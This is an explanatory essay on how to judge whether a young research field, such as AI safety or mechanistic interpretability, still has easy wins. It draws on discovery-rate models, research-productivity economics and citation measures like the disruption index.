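# How to judge whether a young research field still has easy wins

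## What counts as an easy win, and why might a field run out of them?

An easy win is a worthwhile result that a competent newcomer could reach with little time, money or prior training. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems in a field first, so easy wins can run out. Advisers often steer students toward young fields because fewer people have worked there, so more easy wins should be left. Others say the easy wins in those same fields are gone. A student who hears both has to decide whom to believe before committing what may be several years.

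The optimistic view is easy to find in AI safety. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the social-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the field "really is very young", with new research directions "cropping up all the time". It rates the field as moderately tractable, but says this rating is very uncertain. *AGI safety career advice* also describes the field as young and small, and says "there's a lot to be done".

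AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm might come from people misusing a system, or from a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not want. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers test current models for dangerous abilities, look for better ways to train them on human feedback, or design controls meant to hold even if the model is unsafe. Others do more mathematical work, looking for properties that would make future systems safe and for ways to check them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the workforce at about 600 full-time equivalents on the technical side and 500 on the non-technical side, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. Those counts probably miss people, since a lot of relevant research goes on under other names.

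Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, one branch of this work, try to explain what a neural network does from its internal parts and activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so they cannot tell directly why it gave an answer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hope that progress will give people greater assurance about how AI systems behave.

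Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard recipe. If h is the list of activations, D the dictionary and z the list of feature strengths, the aim is h ≈ Dz with most entries of z at zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − Dz‖² plus a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, that grows with total feature strength. A researcher or another language model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes what that feature represents.

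### Comparing problems

A common way to compare problems scores them on importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a forerunner of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014:

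good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The formula multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the units in the middle cancel. Importance is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability is how much progress a proportional increase in effort would produce. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem has received relative to its importance, but the formula counts importance separately, so its last factor depends only on how much effort is already going in.

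Measuring tractability per doubling of the workforce can mislead a newcomer, because the value of one more person can fall while tractability stays the same. Suppose every doubling solves another 10 percent of a problem. When the field grows from 10 researchers to 20, each added person contributes 1 percent on average. When it grows from 1,000 to 2,000, each contributes 0.01 percent, a hundredth as much.

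Readers discussing Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) wrote out the general case. Let u(R) be the good that effort R achieves and U the good of solving the whole problem. Multiplying tractability, R·u′(R)/U, by neglectedness, 1/R, and by U gives u′(R), the good done by the next unit of effort. If u grows with the logarithm of R, tractability stays constant while u′(R) shrinks in proportion to 1/R. On that model, the growth of technical AI safety from 300 people to 600 would have halved, but not eliminated, what the next newcomer adds.

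Logarithmic returns are a default assumption when little is known about a problem, and some problems plainly don't fit it. One commenter on Kwa's post gave the example of COVID vaccines. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease emerged, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would have added almost nothing to the chance of solving the problem, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have added much more. A very small research field may be in the same position. Until somebody builds shared tools and datasets, a newcomer may be able to do little in a few weeks.

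A field's yield is the number of new results of a given value per unit of research effort. Saturation occurs when researchers have found most of the results that current tools can reach, so further effort produces little that is new. Yield and tractability can differ, because a field can produce findings at a steady rate without making progress on its central problem.

Neglect doesn't guarantee easy wins either. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing causes almost two thirds of global ill health, yet only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its underlying causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Kwa quotes an extreme case from Richard Hamming of Bell Labs, where nobody worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because "we do not have an attack." Conversely, machine learning was busy and well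 funded when Scott Alexander contrasted it with physics in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, yet it kept producing exciting discoveries because earlier generations had lacked the computers to make them.

80,000 Hours accepts part of this point, and treats neglect as a good sign only when other people are ignoring a problem "for bad reasons", such as not valuing what solving it would achieve. The essay *against neglectedness* argues that the organisation still gives neglect too much weight. On either view, a student can infer little from a field's low headcount without knowing the reason for it.

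### Publishable, true, useful

The term "easy win" also conflates three kinds of success. A result may be easy to publish, meaning that peers will accept it as a contribution. It may be true, meaning that it holds up when other people repeat the work with better controls. And it may be useful, meaning that it serves the field's purpose, which for AI safety is to make serious harm less likely.

*Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (Works in Progress, 2022) argues that academics compete for publications and citations, and that their work doesn't have to be "useful or even true". Citations may once have tracked quality well, but they became a target, and researchers learned to produce more by lowering their standards and exaggerating their results.

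SAE research has examples of each kind of gap. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that claims about what a feature means, what the model computes and what helps with a task each need their own tests. Some common interpretability scores are weak evidence that a claim is true, because in several settings they were about the same for a trained network as for one with randomised weights. A good score therefore need not reflect anything the network learned.

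An edit to a network can also work for the wrong reason. In one counterexample from the survey, experimenters changed a model's answer by altering its activations along a direction meant to represent a concept. The direction combined a part that correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output with another that affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit therefore changed the answer through a pathway that the model had not been using. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the answer, but it would be false to conclude that the model normally uses this direction to represent the concept.

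A method's usefulness also depends on the alternatives. In a benchmark for steering which language a model writes in, a method that used SAE features scored 42.3, while a simpler one that worked directly on the activations scored 84.5. The two set-ups also used different layers of the model, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Still, a practitioner choosing between those two pipelines would take the simpler one. Barez and colleagues also observe that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption they call "largely untested".

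A merely publishable result can still be useful to a student. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top-20 machine learning PhD programme probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper plus a third-author paper at a major conference, so a student who needs those papers has good reason to look for problems that produce them quickly. The trouble comes when an adviser who has seen many quick papers says the field has easy wins, and the student takes this as a promise about safety. A new tool can make papers easy to produce almost at once, but it takes longer to find out which of them hold up, and may take longer still to find out whether any of them helped.

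### Age as a proxy

A field's age is part of the advice because it is easy to observe and tracks, though very loosely, how much work people have done in the field. Ten people working for twenty years put in 200 person-years, and 600 people put in the same amount in four months.

It can even be hard to say when a field began. The name "mechanistic interpretability" is fairly recent, but Barez and colleagues trace the research back to work from 1986 on how networks spread a concept across many units, and to a 1991 analysis of the internal states of a small language network. SAEs descend from sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to break natural images into simple components and compare them with the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Counting from 1986, the field is about forty years old. But it took until mid-2024 for researchers to extract features from models with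 billions of parameters, so a student who joined the field then still found unexplored problems.

Saturation is relative to current tools, so a field's age is a poor measure of it. In Alexander's analogy, foragers who have stripped the land around their camp then find a cave full of mushrooms. The date of a field's last new tool or object of study, along with the number of people who have worked with it since, is more informative than the field's founding date. Alexander's foragers also differ in height, and a tall one can pick fruit near camp that the others can't reach. Similarly, a problem that is easy for a student with two years of machine learning may be out of reach for a student with none, so a claim about easy wins should be made about a particular kind of newcomer.

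### Why insiders and critics misjudge

People inside a field are poorly placed to judge what a beginner would find easy, even though they know the field best. *AGI safety career advice* notes that being excellent at something seldom feels that way, because "your own abilities set your baseline for what feels normal". An experienced researcher who guesses that a problem would take a week may be overlooking the years of practice that make that speed possible. Advisers who want their field to grow also have a motive to make it sound welcoming.

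Selection adds to this. Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. Bob picks an easier problem, gets modest but tangible results, and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, it fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth objects that the field ends up working on the wrong problems, but the same process would also distort advice, because the people still around to give it are disproportionately those who got results early.

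Insiders can also be too pessimistic. Works in Progress reports that when eminent life scientists die unexpectedly, their collaborators publish less and newcomers enter the area. The newcomers' work is disproportionately likely to be influential, which suggests that at least some of those areas had opportunities the established researchers were not pursuing.

Whether a critic sees easy wins in a field depends partly on what that critic counts as progress. Wentworth compares most safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there, and counts almost none of their output as progress on the problems that matter. By that standard, a field could produce solid results every week and still have no easy wins. One later reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability",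 and attributed most of the complaint to a preference for physics-style approaches. Another reviewer found the description insightful. Wentworth had already allowed that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. The two sides may agree that a problem is easy and disagree only about whether solving it helps. 80,000 Hours warns that anyone entering AI safety will probably find somebody who thinks their work is useless, whatever they choose, so one critic's dismissal of a research agenda is weak evidence that its easy wins have gone.

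Several kinds of evidence depend less on the speaker's temperament. Citation patterns may show whether new papers replace the work they build on or merely add to it. When separate teams keep reaching the same result independently, that gives a clue to how many results remain within reach. Researchers can also spend the same effort on every problem in a fixed list and count how many they solve. Expert judgment is more informative when the experts make predictions that others can later score. Old claims can now be checked too, including the one newcomers heard in 2022, that mechanistic interpretability was full of easy wins.

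## How quickly do discoveries get harder as a field is worked?

How soon a field runs out of easy wins depends on how much harder each discovery makes the next one. Economists and statisticians have modeled this in several ways, and a few people have tried to measure it. In all the models, yield falls as researchers work through a fixed stock of problems. The models differ in how fast it falls and how much is left afterwards, but a field's first years can look much the same under any of them.

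### Foragers and the walk to the frontier

In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, Alexander imagines foragers who have twelve hours of daylight and can gather 100 points of food an hour on untouched ground. The first forager picks at the edge of camp and brings home 1,200 points. Later foragers find that ground bare. Alexander supposes that land six hours away is half depleted, so someone who walks there has half the day left to pick at half the rate, and brings home 300 points.

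In research, the walk stands for the years of study it takes to reach the edge of what people already know, which economists call the burden of knowledge. Ben Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were growing. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) cites this as evidence that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Alexander quotes Jones and Weinberg's finding that physicists who won a Nobel Prize for work done since 1980 were 48 on average when they did it. Great physicists tended to be young in the 1920s and 1930s, when quantum mechanics was new. Career politics could explain some of this, since a scientist may need seniority to run a laboratory and get the credit. Alexander guesses that trends like these are about 75 percent mechanical and 25 percent political.

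Beginners and part-timers do worst in this model. Alexander compares a full-time forager with a weaver who can spare two hours a day. On fresh ground the forager gathers six times as much because she has six times as long. Once the land near camp is 99 percent depleted and the land three hours away is half depleted, the weaver gets 2 points, while the forager walks for three hours, picks for nine and gets 450, which is 225 times as much. Easy wins are the ones within the weaver's reach, so they can disappear while full-time researchers are still doing well.

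The psychologist Adam Mastroianni doesn't believe that researchers must make the long walk before they can contribute. In *Ideas aren't getting harder to find*, Mastroianni (2022) points out that PhD students do original research from their first day, and that nobody has to read Darwin to work in evolutionary biology. New knowledge replaces and compresses the old, much as a stove spares its owner from learning to tend a fire. This is a fair objection to the idea that students must absorb everything that came before, but it is weaker against the forager model, since students can often start early only because a supervisor who has already made the walk chooses the problem for them.

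### Drawing results at random

Foragers can see where they are going. At the other extreme, researchers might find results at random, which is the case Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2017) model in *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery*. The name comes from a puzzle about someone trying to collect a full set of coupons by opening packets that each contain one. The first few packets nearly always hold a new coupon, but later ones mostly hold duplicates.

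Suppose a field has M results, all equally easy, and each try turns up one of them at random. The chance that a try misses any particular result is 1 − 1/M, so the chance that T tries all miss it is (1 − 1/M)^T. If researchers already know a share r₀ at the start, then:

expected share known after T tries = 1 − (1 − r₀)(1 − 1/M)^T

Suppose a field has 100 results, none of them known yet, and each try finds one of the 100 at random. Researchers will have found about 40 percent after 50 tries, 63 percent after 100 and 87 percent after 200. The first 50 tries yield about 40 new results and the last 50 only about 9. The later tries are no harder, but more of them turn up results that somebody has already found.

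Real problems differ in difficulty. A result with chance p of being found per try has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^T of being found within T tries, and adding up these chances over all the unknown results gives the expected number found. If a field has 10 easy results, each with a 0.05 chance per try, and 500 hard ones, each with a chance of 0.001, then half of all tries land on an easy result and half on a hard one. If a second field has the same 10 easy results but 5,000 harder ones, each with a chance of 0.0001, half of its tries also land on the harder results.

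| Tries | Easy results found, of 10 (either field) | Hard results found, of 500 (first field) | Harder results found, of 5,000 (second field) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 24 | 25 |
| 200 | 10 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 316 | 476 |

After 50 tries, the easy results are nearly gone from both fields. The expected numbers of results found differ by less than one, while luck typically shifts either total by about three. Someone who watched those tries could not tell which field they were in, even though one has about 476 results left and the other about 4,975. Early speed mostly reflects the number of easy results and the total chance of hitting something in the tail, so it is almost no guide to how many separate results make up that tail.

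The same numbers also explain why two honest advisers can disagree about one field. After 50 tries in the first field, over 90 percent of the easy results are gone, so a beginner who can manage only easy results has missed nearly all of them. But about 95 percent of the hard results remain for someone willing to make hundreds of tries.

Vempaty and colleagues also let results differ in value. If the easy results are also the most valuable, most of the value comes early. If valuable results are rare, a field can produce many findings before it produces much of value. The model's main weakness is that real researchers read each other's papers and avoid known results, so they waste fewer tries than a coupon collector does. But many of their tries find nothing.

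### Smaller asteroids and smaller mammals

A discovery curve plots cumulative discoveries, or their size, against time or effort. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (Arbesman, 2011) plots size over time for minor planets (mostly asteroids), mammal species and chemical elements. People have been discovering all three for centuries, and it is fairly clear what counts as a discovery. Arbesman assumed that larger asteroids and mammals are easier to find. He assumed that heavier elements are harder to find, because they tend to be rare and unstable, so he used the inverse of atomic weight for elements. He then averaged these measures for each year's discoveries and fitted an exponential decline.

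| What people discovered | Years | Decay rate per year | Time to halve | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets (diameter) | 1802–2008 | 0.0250 | 28 years | 0.93 |
| Mammal species (body mass) | 1760–2003 | 0.0258 | 27 years | 0.31 |
| Chemical elements (inverse atomic weight) | 1669–2006 | 0.00748 | 93 years | 0.35 |

R-squared is the share of the variation in the yearly averages that the fitted curve accounts for. At 0.93, the minor planets follow the curve closely. Astronomers found the big ones first and worked steadily down. For mammals and elements, the curve leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Their average size drifted in the expected direction over the centuries, but the curve would not help much in predicting the next decade's finds, and the fit is too loose to show that the decline was exponential rather than, for example, a series of steps. Most mammals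 are small anyway, as Arbesman notes, so part of the trend may reflect which animals were left to find.

The number of discoveries often stayed steady or grew while their size fell. Zoologists kept describing about 250 new mammal species a decade, and the number of known minor planets grew almost exponentially. Arbesman explains this by treating the rate of discovery as effort multiplied by ease. More people with better telescopes can find asteroids faster every year even though each remaining asteroid is harder to see. The number of papers in a field can therefore rise even as the field gets much harder.

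The decay rates are also measured per calendar year rather than per unit of effort, so they don't transfer to other fields. A field that doubles its workforce every few years would get through its easy discoveries far faster than one where a few dozen naturalists went out each summer.

### Output per researcher

Bloom and colleagues looked at industry, where effort is easier to measure. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of something useful, such as crop yields or the density of transistors on a chip, divided by the number of researchers trying to improve it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker.

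Chip density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year, halving roughly every ten years. The size of the fall depends on whose spending is counted. The most conservative measure gives a factor of 8, and Intel's spending alone gives a factor of 347. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold.

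Most of that 41-fold fall comes from the increase in researchers, because productivity growth itself slowed by less than half. Mastroianni objects that nobody knows how fast chips would have improved if the number of researchers had stayed the same. If 2,000 people were hired to remodel one kitchen, output per person would fall, but that wouldn't mean kitchens had become harder to remodel. Works in Progress adds that researchers may have become worse at making discoveries even if discoveries haven't become harder to make. For example, it suggests that research has shifted from industrial laboratories to less efficient universities, and that high rents keep people out of the most innovative cities.

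Mastroianni also finds it suspicious that Bloom and colleagues found a decline wherever they looked, in young and old industries alike. But their data include exceptions. Research productivity for cotton rose slightly on one of their two measures. In cancer research, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues conclude that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder, so a newcomer to a young field might arrive too early as well as too late.

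### Crowding or depletion?

Researchers could be getting less done each because they duplicate one another's work or because they have used up the good problems. Economists separate the two with an idea production function:

dA/dt = d · L^a · A^b

A is the stock of ideas and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. L is the number of researchers, and the d on the right is a constant. The exponent a determines how many more discoveries are made when more people work at the same time. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If a is below 1, they make fewer than that, because some duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. With a at 0.75, doubling the researchers produces only 68 percent more discoveries.

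The exponent b describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. They make it easier when b is above 0 and harder, through depletion, when b is below 0. If b is −1, for instance, each researcher's output halves whenever the stock of ideas doubles.

Bloom and colleagues assumed that a was 1 and estimated β, which equals 1 − b. For the US economy they got 3.4, so b is −2.4, which is severe depletion. For chips they got only 0.2, so b is 0.8, which is surprising because chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find. A b of 0.8 means that past progress made it easier to add a given number of transistors, but not by enough to keep density doubling every two years without more researchers.

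The sign of b therefore depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues treat each idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and admit that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" By that standard, chips do show depletion. But a student looking for easy wins wants to know how many worthwhile results are within reach, and a growth rate doesn't measure that. Also, none of the cases is a young academic field.

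The assumption about a affects how far research productivity appears to have fallen. If a were 0.5, the 18-fold increase in chip researchers would count as only about a fourfold increase in effective effort. Research productivity would still have fallen, and Bloom and colleagues base their argument on this. They add that gradual hiring should cause less duplication than a sudden doubling, and that measuring effort by wages already gives less weight to less talented recruits.

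The national data can't separate crowding from depletion. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the series for US productivity and researcher numbers. Both had risen so steadily that their correlation was about 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations are worth only about 3 for estimating the exponents for crowding and depletion separately. They could estimate the ratio a/β, at about 0.25, so in the long run productivity grows about a quarter as fast as research effort. They could not even rule out, at the usual statistical threshold, that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

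A newcomer would want to know which exponent accounts for the difficulty, because crowding and depletion have different remedies. Moving to a part of the field where few people work helps with crowding, but it helps with depletion only if that part has its own problems that nobody has worked on yet.

More recent evidence points away from depletion, at least for inventions. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending rose. Productivity still grew faster at firms whose patenting grew faster, but the part of firms' growth that patents didn't account for declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. Patents are a flawed count of ideas, though. Erdil and colleagues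 warn that changes in patent law can alter how many people file without any change in research, and a firm can file more patents that are each worth less. Both findings could be right, because Bloom and colleagues measured the results of research while Fort and colleagues counted patents.

### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

Often there is no data at all, and a researcher must decide whether to start on a problem that could take a month or a lifetime. Cotton-Barratt proposes a simple way to think about this. Assume that a problem yields once people have put in some unknown amount of effort D, and not before. If nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D, then it is about as likely to lie between 1 and 2 person-months as between 100 and 200. With x as the least effort that could plausibly be enough and y as the most, the chance of success by the time effort reaches z is:

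chance of success by z = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Suppose x is 1 person-month and y is 1,024 person-months. Each of the ten doublings between them then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, so the first month of work after the starting point adds as much as the last 512 months. People usually assume logarithmic returns like these when they compare problems, but here the returns follow from not knowing how much work one problem will take.

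Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a whole field. If its problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with similar numbers at each level, and harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, then each doubling of total effort should again produce about the same benefit. The coupon-collector model gives a similar result under those conditions. Suppose each try has a 0.05 chance of finding each of 10 results, a 0.005 chance for each of another 10 and a 0.0005 chance for each of a last 10, and otherwise finds nothing. Researchers will have found about 9 of the first group after 50 tries, 9 of the second after 500 and 9 of the third after 5,000, so each group takes ten times as many tries as the one before.

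The logarithmic approximation holds up reasonably well when researchers choose problems badly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, and researchers spread their effort evenly because they can't tell which are easy. They solve 16 problems with 200 units of effort and 58 with 1,000. Between those two points, the value of one more unit falls to about a quarter of what it was, while under logarithmic returns it would fall to a fifth. The approximation gets worse near the end. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the value of another unit falls by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2, because researchers have fewer unsolved problems to spread their effort over.

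Cotton-Barratt cautions that the logarithmic rule can break down towards the beginning or end of a field, so it may be unreliable for judging a young one. The rule also assumes that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

### New tools and successive S-curves

Every model so far assumes a fixed stock of problems. Mastroianni's main objection is that no such stock exists, because discoveries raise new questions and new instruments bring old ones within reach. He compares science to people trying to reach space by building ever taller elevators. Each elevator is harder to build than the last, so pessimists conclude that nobody will get much higher, but they are proved wrong when someone invents the hot-air balloon.

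He offers his own research as evidence. He published a paper on whether conversations end when people want them to, and he thinks anyone could have run that study a century ago. During the first two years of his PhD he pitched 59 ideas to his adviser, and two became projects. They dropped only 26 percent of the rest because somebody had already done them. If depletion were the main obstacle, that share should have been higher. But this is one psychologist's record, and most of the other ideas failed because they weren't very interesting. A shortage of interesting ideas is also a kind of scarcity. Still, the share of new ideas that have already been done gives some clue to how much remains.

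Mastroianni adds that many published findings fail when other scientists repeat them, which makes some easy discoveries available again. Newcomers can benefit, since checking a doubtful result may take less skill than having the original idea. But the failures also cast doubt on some of the field's earlier easy wins.

The growth of a single technology often follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a plateau. Electrification began with decades of experiments, then grew rapidly from the 1880s until nearly everyone had power. Progress over longer periods comes from one S-curve after another. Works in Progress gives the example of music, where progressive rock produces less that is new than it did in the 1970s, but hyperpop produced a lot in the late 2010s. A listener who followed only progressive rock would think that music as a whole was running out of new ideas.

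Erdil and colleagues' data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, include one of these changes. From 2013 to 2024, programmers kept finding ways to get the same strength of play from less computing. Most of the gains came in small steps, but a large jump came in 2020, when the developers added neural networks. Nobody could have predicted the size of that jump by extending the earlier curve. AI has since become a new tool of this kind for mathematicians.

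Bloom and colleagues anticipated the S-curve argument. If new product lines made up for depletion in old ones, research productivity should have held steady across the whole economy. By their measure, it fell. So new curves have not arrived fast enough, or risen steeply enough, to offset the slowdown without many more researchers. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and the pace of growth depends on the balance between the two. Growth has sped up over the long run of history, so the slowdown of the past 50 years or so is the exception.

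For someone choosing a field, the two views conflict less than they seem to, because a student works with the tools that exist during a few particular years. The prospect of a better tool is little help to someone with three years of funding in a lab that uses an existing one, unless they are in a position to build the better tool.

### Why an early curve can't fix the ceiling

Fitting an S-curve to a field's early discoveries doesn't reveal where they will level out. The usual formula is K/(1 + Ae^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and A is a constant that sets the starting point. Early on, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, so the curve is almost exactly (K/A)e^(rt). The data therefore determine the ratio K/A but not K itself, because a high ceiling with a large A fits as well as a low ceiling with a small A.

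Two fields that each start with 10 known results and grow at the same initial rate look much alike early on, even if one has a ceiling of 1,000 results and the other 10,000. When pure exponential growth would have brought them to 50 results, they have about 48 and 50. When it would have brought them to 100, they have about 92 and 99. A few missed papers, or a disagreement about what counts as a result, would hide that difference.

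Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species exist. *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* reports that curves fitted to very incomplete inventories give totals that are too low. The number of known land snail and slug species is still rising quickly, and *Adapting mark-recapture methods to estimating accepted species-level diversity* warns that extrapolating to an upper limit is "likely to be futile" because the error bars become so large. A plateau can also mislead, because it can mean either that few species remain or that fewer people are looking. The number of known ant species seemed to be levelling off at about four fifths of the total described by 2000, then started climbing again.

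Experts have wrongly believed that their fields had little left to discover. Mastroianni quotes the physicist Albert Michelson, who expected future discoveries to lie "in the sixth place of decimals" shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics. In 1873 a surgeon wrote that surgery had nearly reached its final limits. But some kinds of discovery do run out. In 1880 Ivar Sandström discovered the parathyroid gland, which Arbesman describes as the last major organ found in the human body. Anatomists could be confident that they were nearly done because they had searched the whole body. Someone entering a young research field has no comparable record of what has been searched, and usually sees only the attempts that succeeded. A record of failed attempts and the effort put into each would help distinguish a field that has run out of problems from one where people have stopped looking.

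## Can citation patterns show that a field is filling up?

Few researchers publish their failed attempts, but databases record which papers cite which. People who study science have used those records to build several measures, some of which change as a field grows and ages. Those measures might show when the field's easy wins are running out.

### What the measures take in and give out

The simplest measure is the yearly growth rate in the number of papers a field publishes. Physicists published about 200 papers in 1900 and about 200,000 in 2010, according to *Loss of sustainability in scientific work* (Reisz, Servedio and colleagues, 2022). The number of papers per author barely changed in that time, so most of the growth came from having more physicists. Publication growth is therefore closer to a measure of effort than of success.

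A second measure is the median age of the works that papers cite. A growing field tends to have young references because most of its papers are recent, so a low median age doesn't by itself show that new results are quickly replacing old ones. The number of physics papers doubles about every 12 years, so if physicists picked their references at random from everything in the field, half would be less than 12 years old. In a field that had always doubled every three years, half would be less than three years old.

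Reisz and colleagues corrected for this using about 600,000 papers from the American Physical Society's journals. They divided the citations that each year's papers received by the number expected if every paper had the same chance of being cited. Physicists still strongly preferred work from the past ten years. A nine-year-old paper was about 1/25 as likely to be cited as a new paper with the same number of earlier citations. Physicists may prefer recent work because it is better, or just because they have been reading it.

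Turnover is how much the ranking of a field's most-cited papers changes from one year to the next. It is usually expressed as a rank correlation, which is 1 if the papers keep the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, measures how unequally citations are distributed. It is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper gets nearly all of them.

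### The disruption index

The disruption index is meant to show whether a paper replaced the work it built on or added to it. Funk and Owen-Smith devised it for patents, and Wu, Wang and Evans then applied it to papers, as *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) recounts. To score a paper, an analyst sorts later papers into three groups, often using only those from the first five years:

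D = (Ni − Nj) ÷ (Ni + Nj + Nk)

Ni is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. Nj is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references. Nk is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, people should stop citing that work alongside it, so Ni should be large and D close to 1. If everyone who cites the paper also cites its references, D is negative.

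A longer reference list pushes a paper's D score towards zero, whether the score is positive or negative. Suppose Ni is 30, Nj is 50 and Nk is 120, so D is −20 ÷ 200, or −0.10. If the paper had a longer reference list, more later papers would happen to cite something on it, and Nk might rise to 320. D would then be −20 ÷ 400, or −0.05, even though Ni and Nj hadn't changed. If Ni and Nj were swapped, D would fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

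Longer reference lists in later papers can change the sign of D, although a larger Nk can't. A citing paper with more references is more likely to include one of the original paper's sources, which moves the citing paper from Ni to Nj. If 15 of the 50 papers in Ni moved this way, the swapped paper's score would drop from 0.05 to −0.025.

If a paper has no references, Nj and Nk are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Much of the argument about whether science has become less disruptive stems from this quirk.

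Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, checked the index against 302 Nobel Prize-winning papers. Most scored high. But when Kim and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of citations and references, the prizewinning papers' scores were even more concentrated near the top. Their high scores therefore came largely from how many citations and references they had, rather than from later papers citing them in place of earlier work. The index also misjudges some discoveries that two teams made at the same time, because one citation between the two papers can change a score from 1 to −1.

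### What happens to citations in large fields

The largest study of turnover and inequality is *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). Chu and Evans studied what happens when a field publishes more papers a year. They analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, across the 241 subjects in the Web of Science database.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" reports that the most-cited papers become harder to displace as a field publishes more papers each year. The predicted rank correlation between one year's top 50 and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited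 half of papers fell from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent over the same period.

New papers were also less likely to score as disruptive on the index. The last column of this table shows the share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers per year | Share with D above 0 | Share in the top 5 percent for disruption | Implied number in the top 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
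| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A paper in the largest fields is much less likely to be highly disruptive, but those fields still produce more such papers each year. Longer reference lists could account for part of the fall. They would increase the number of later papers that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself (Nk), pushing scores below the top-5-percent threshold. Papers that do cite it would also be more likely to cite its references, which would move them from Ni to Nj and reduce the share of papers scoring above zero.

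Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. First, reviewers and readers who face too many papers make sense of each one by relating it to work they already know, so authors tie their papers to famous ones and avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new ideas compete with each other. Chu and Evans compare them to grains of sand falling on a pile. If the grains fall slowly, one of them can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none spreads far.

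The second mechanism fits how quickly successful papers become famous. Among papers from 1980 that reached the top 0.1 percent of their field, the predicted median time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a field with 100,000. In the largest fields, papers that become famous usually do so almost at once rather than spreading slowly from reader to reader. Both mechanisms could operate even if good ideas were still plentiful.

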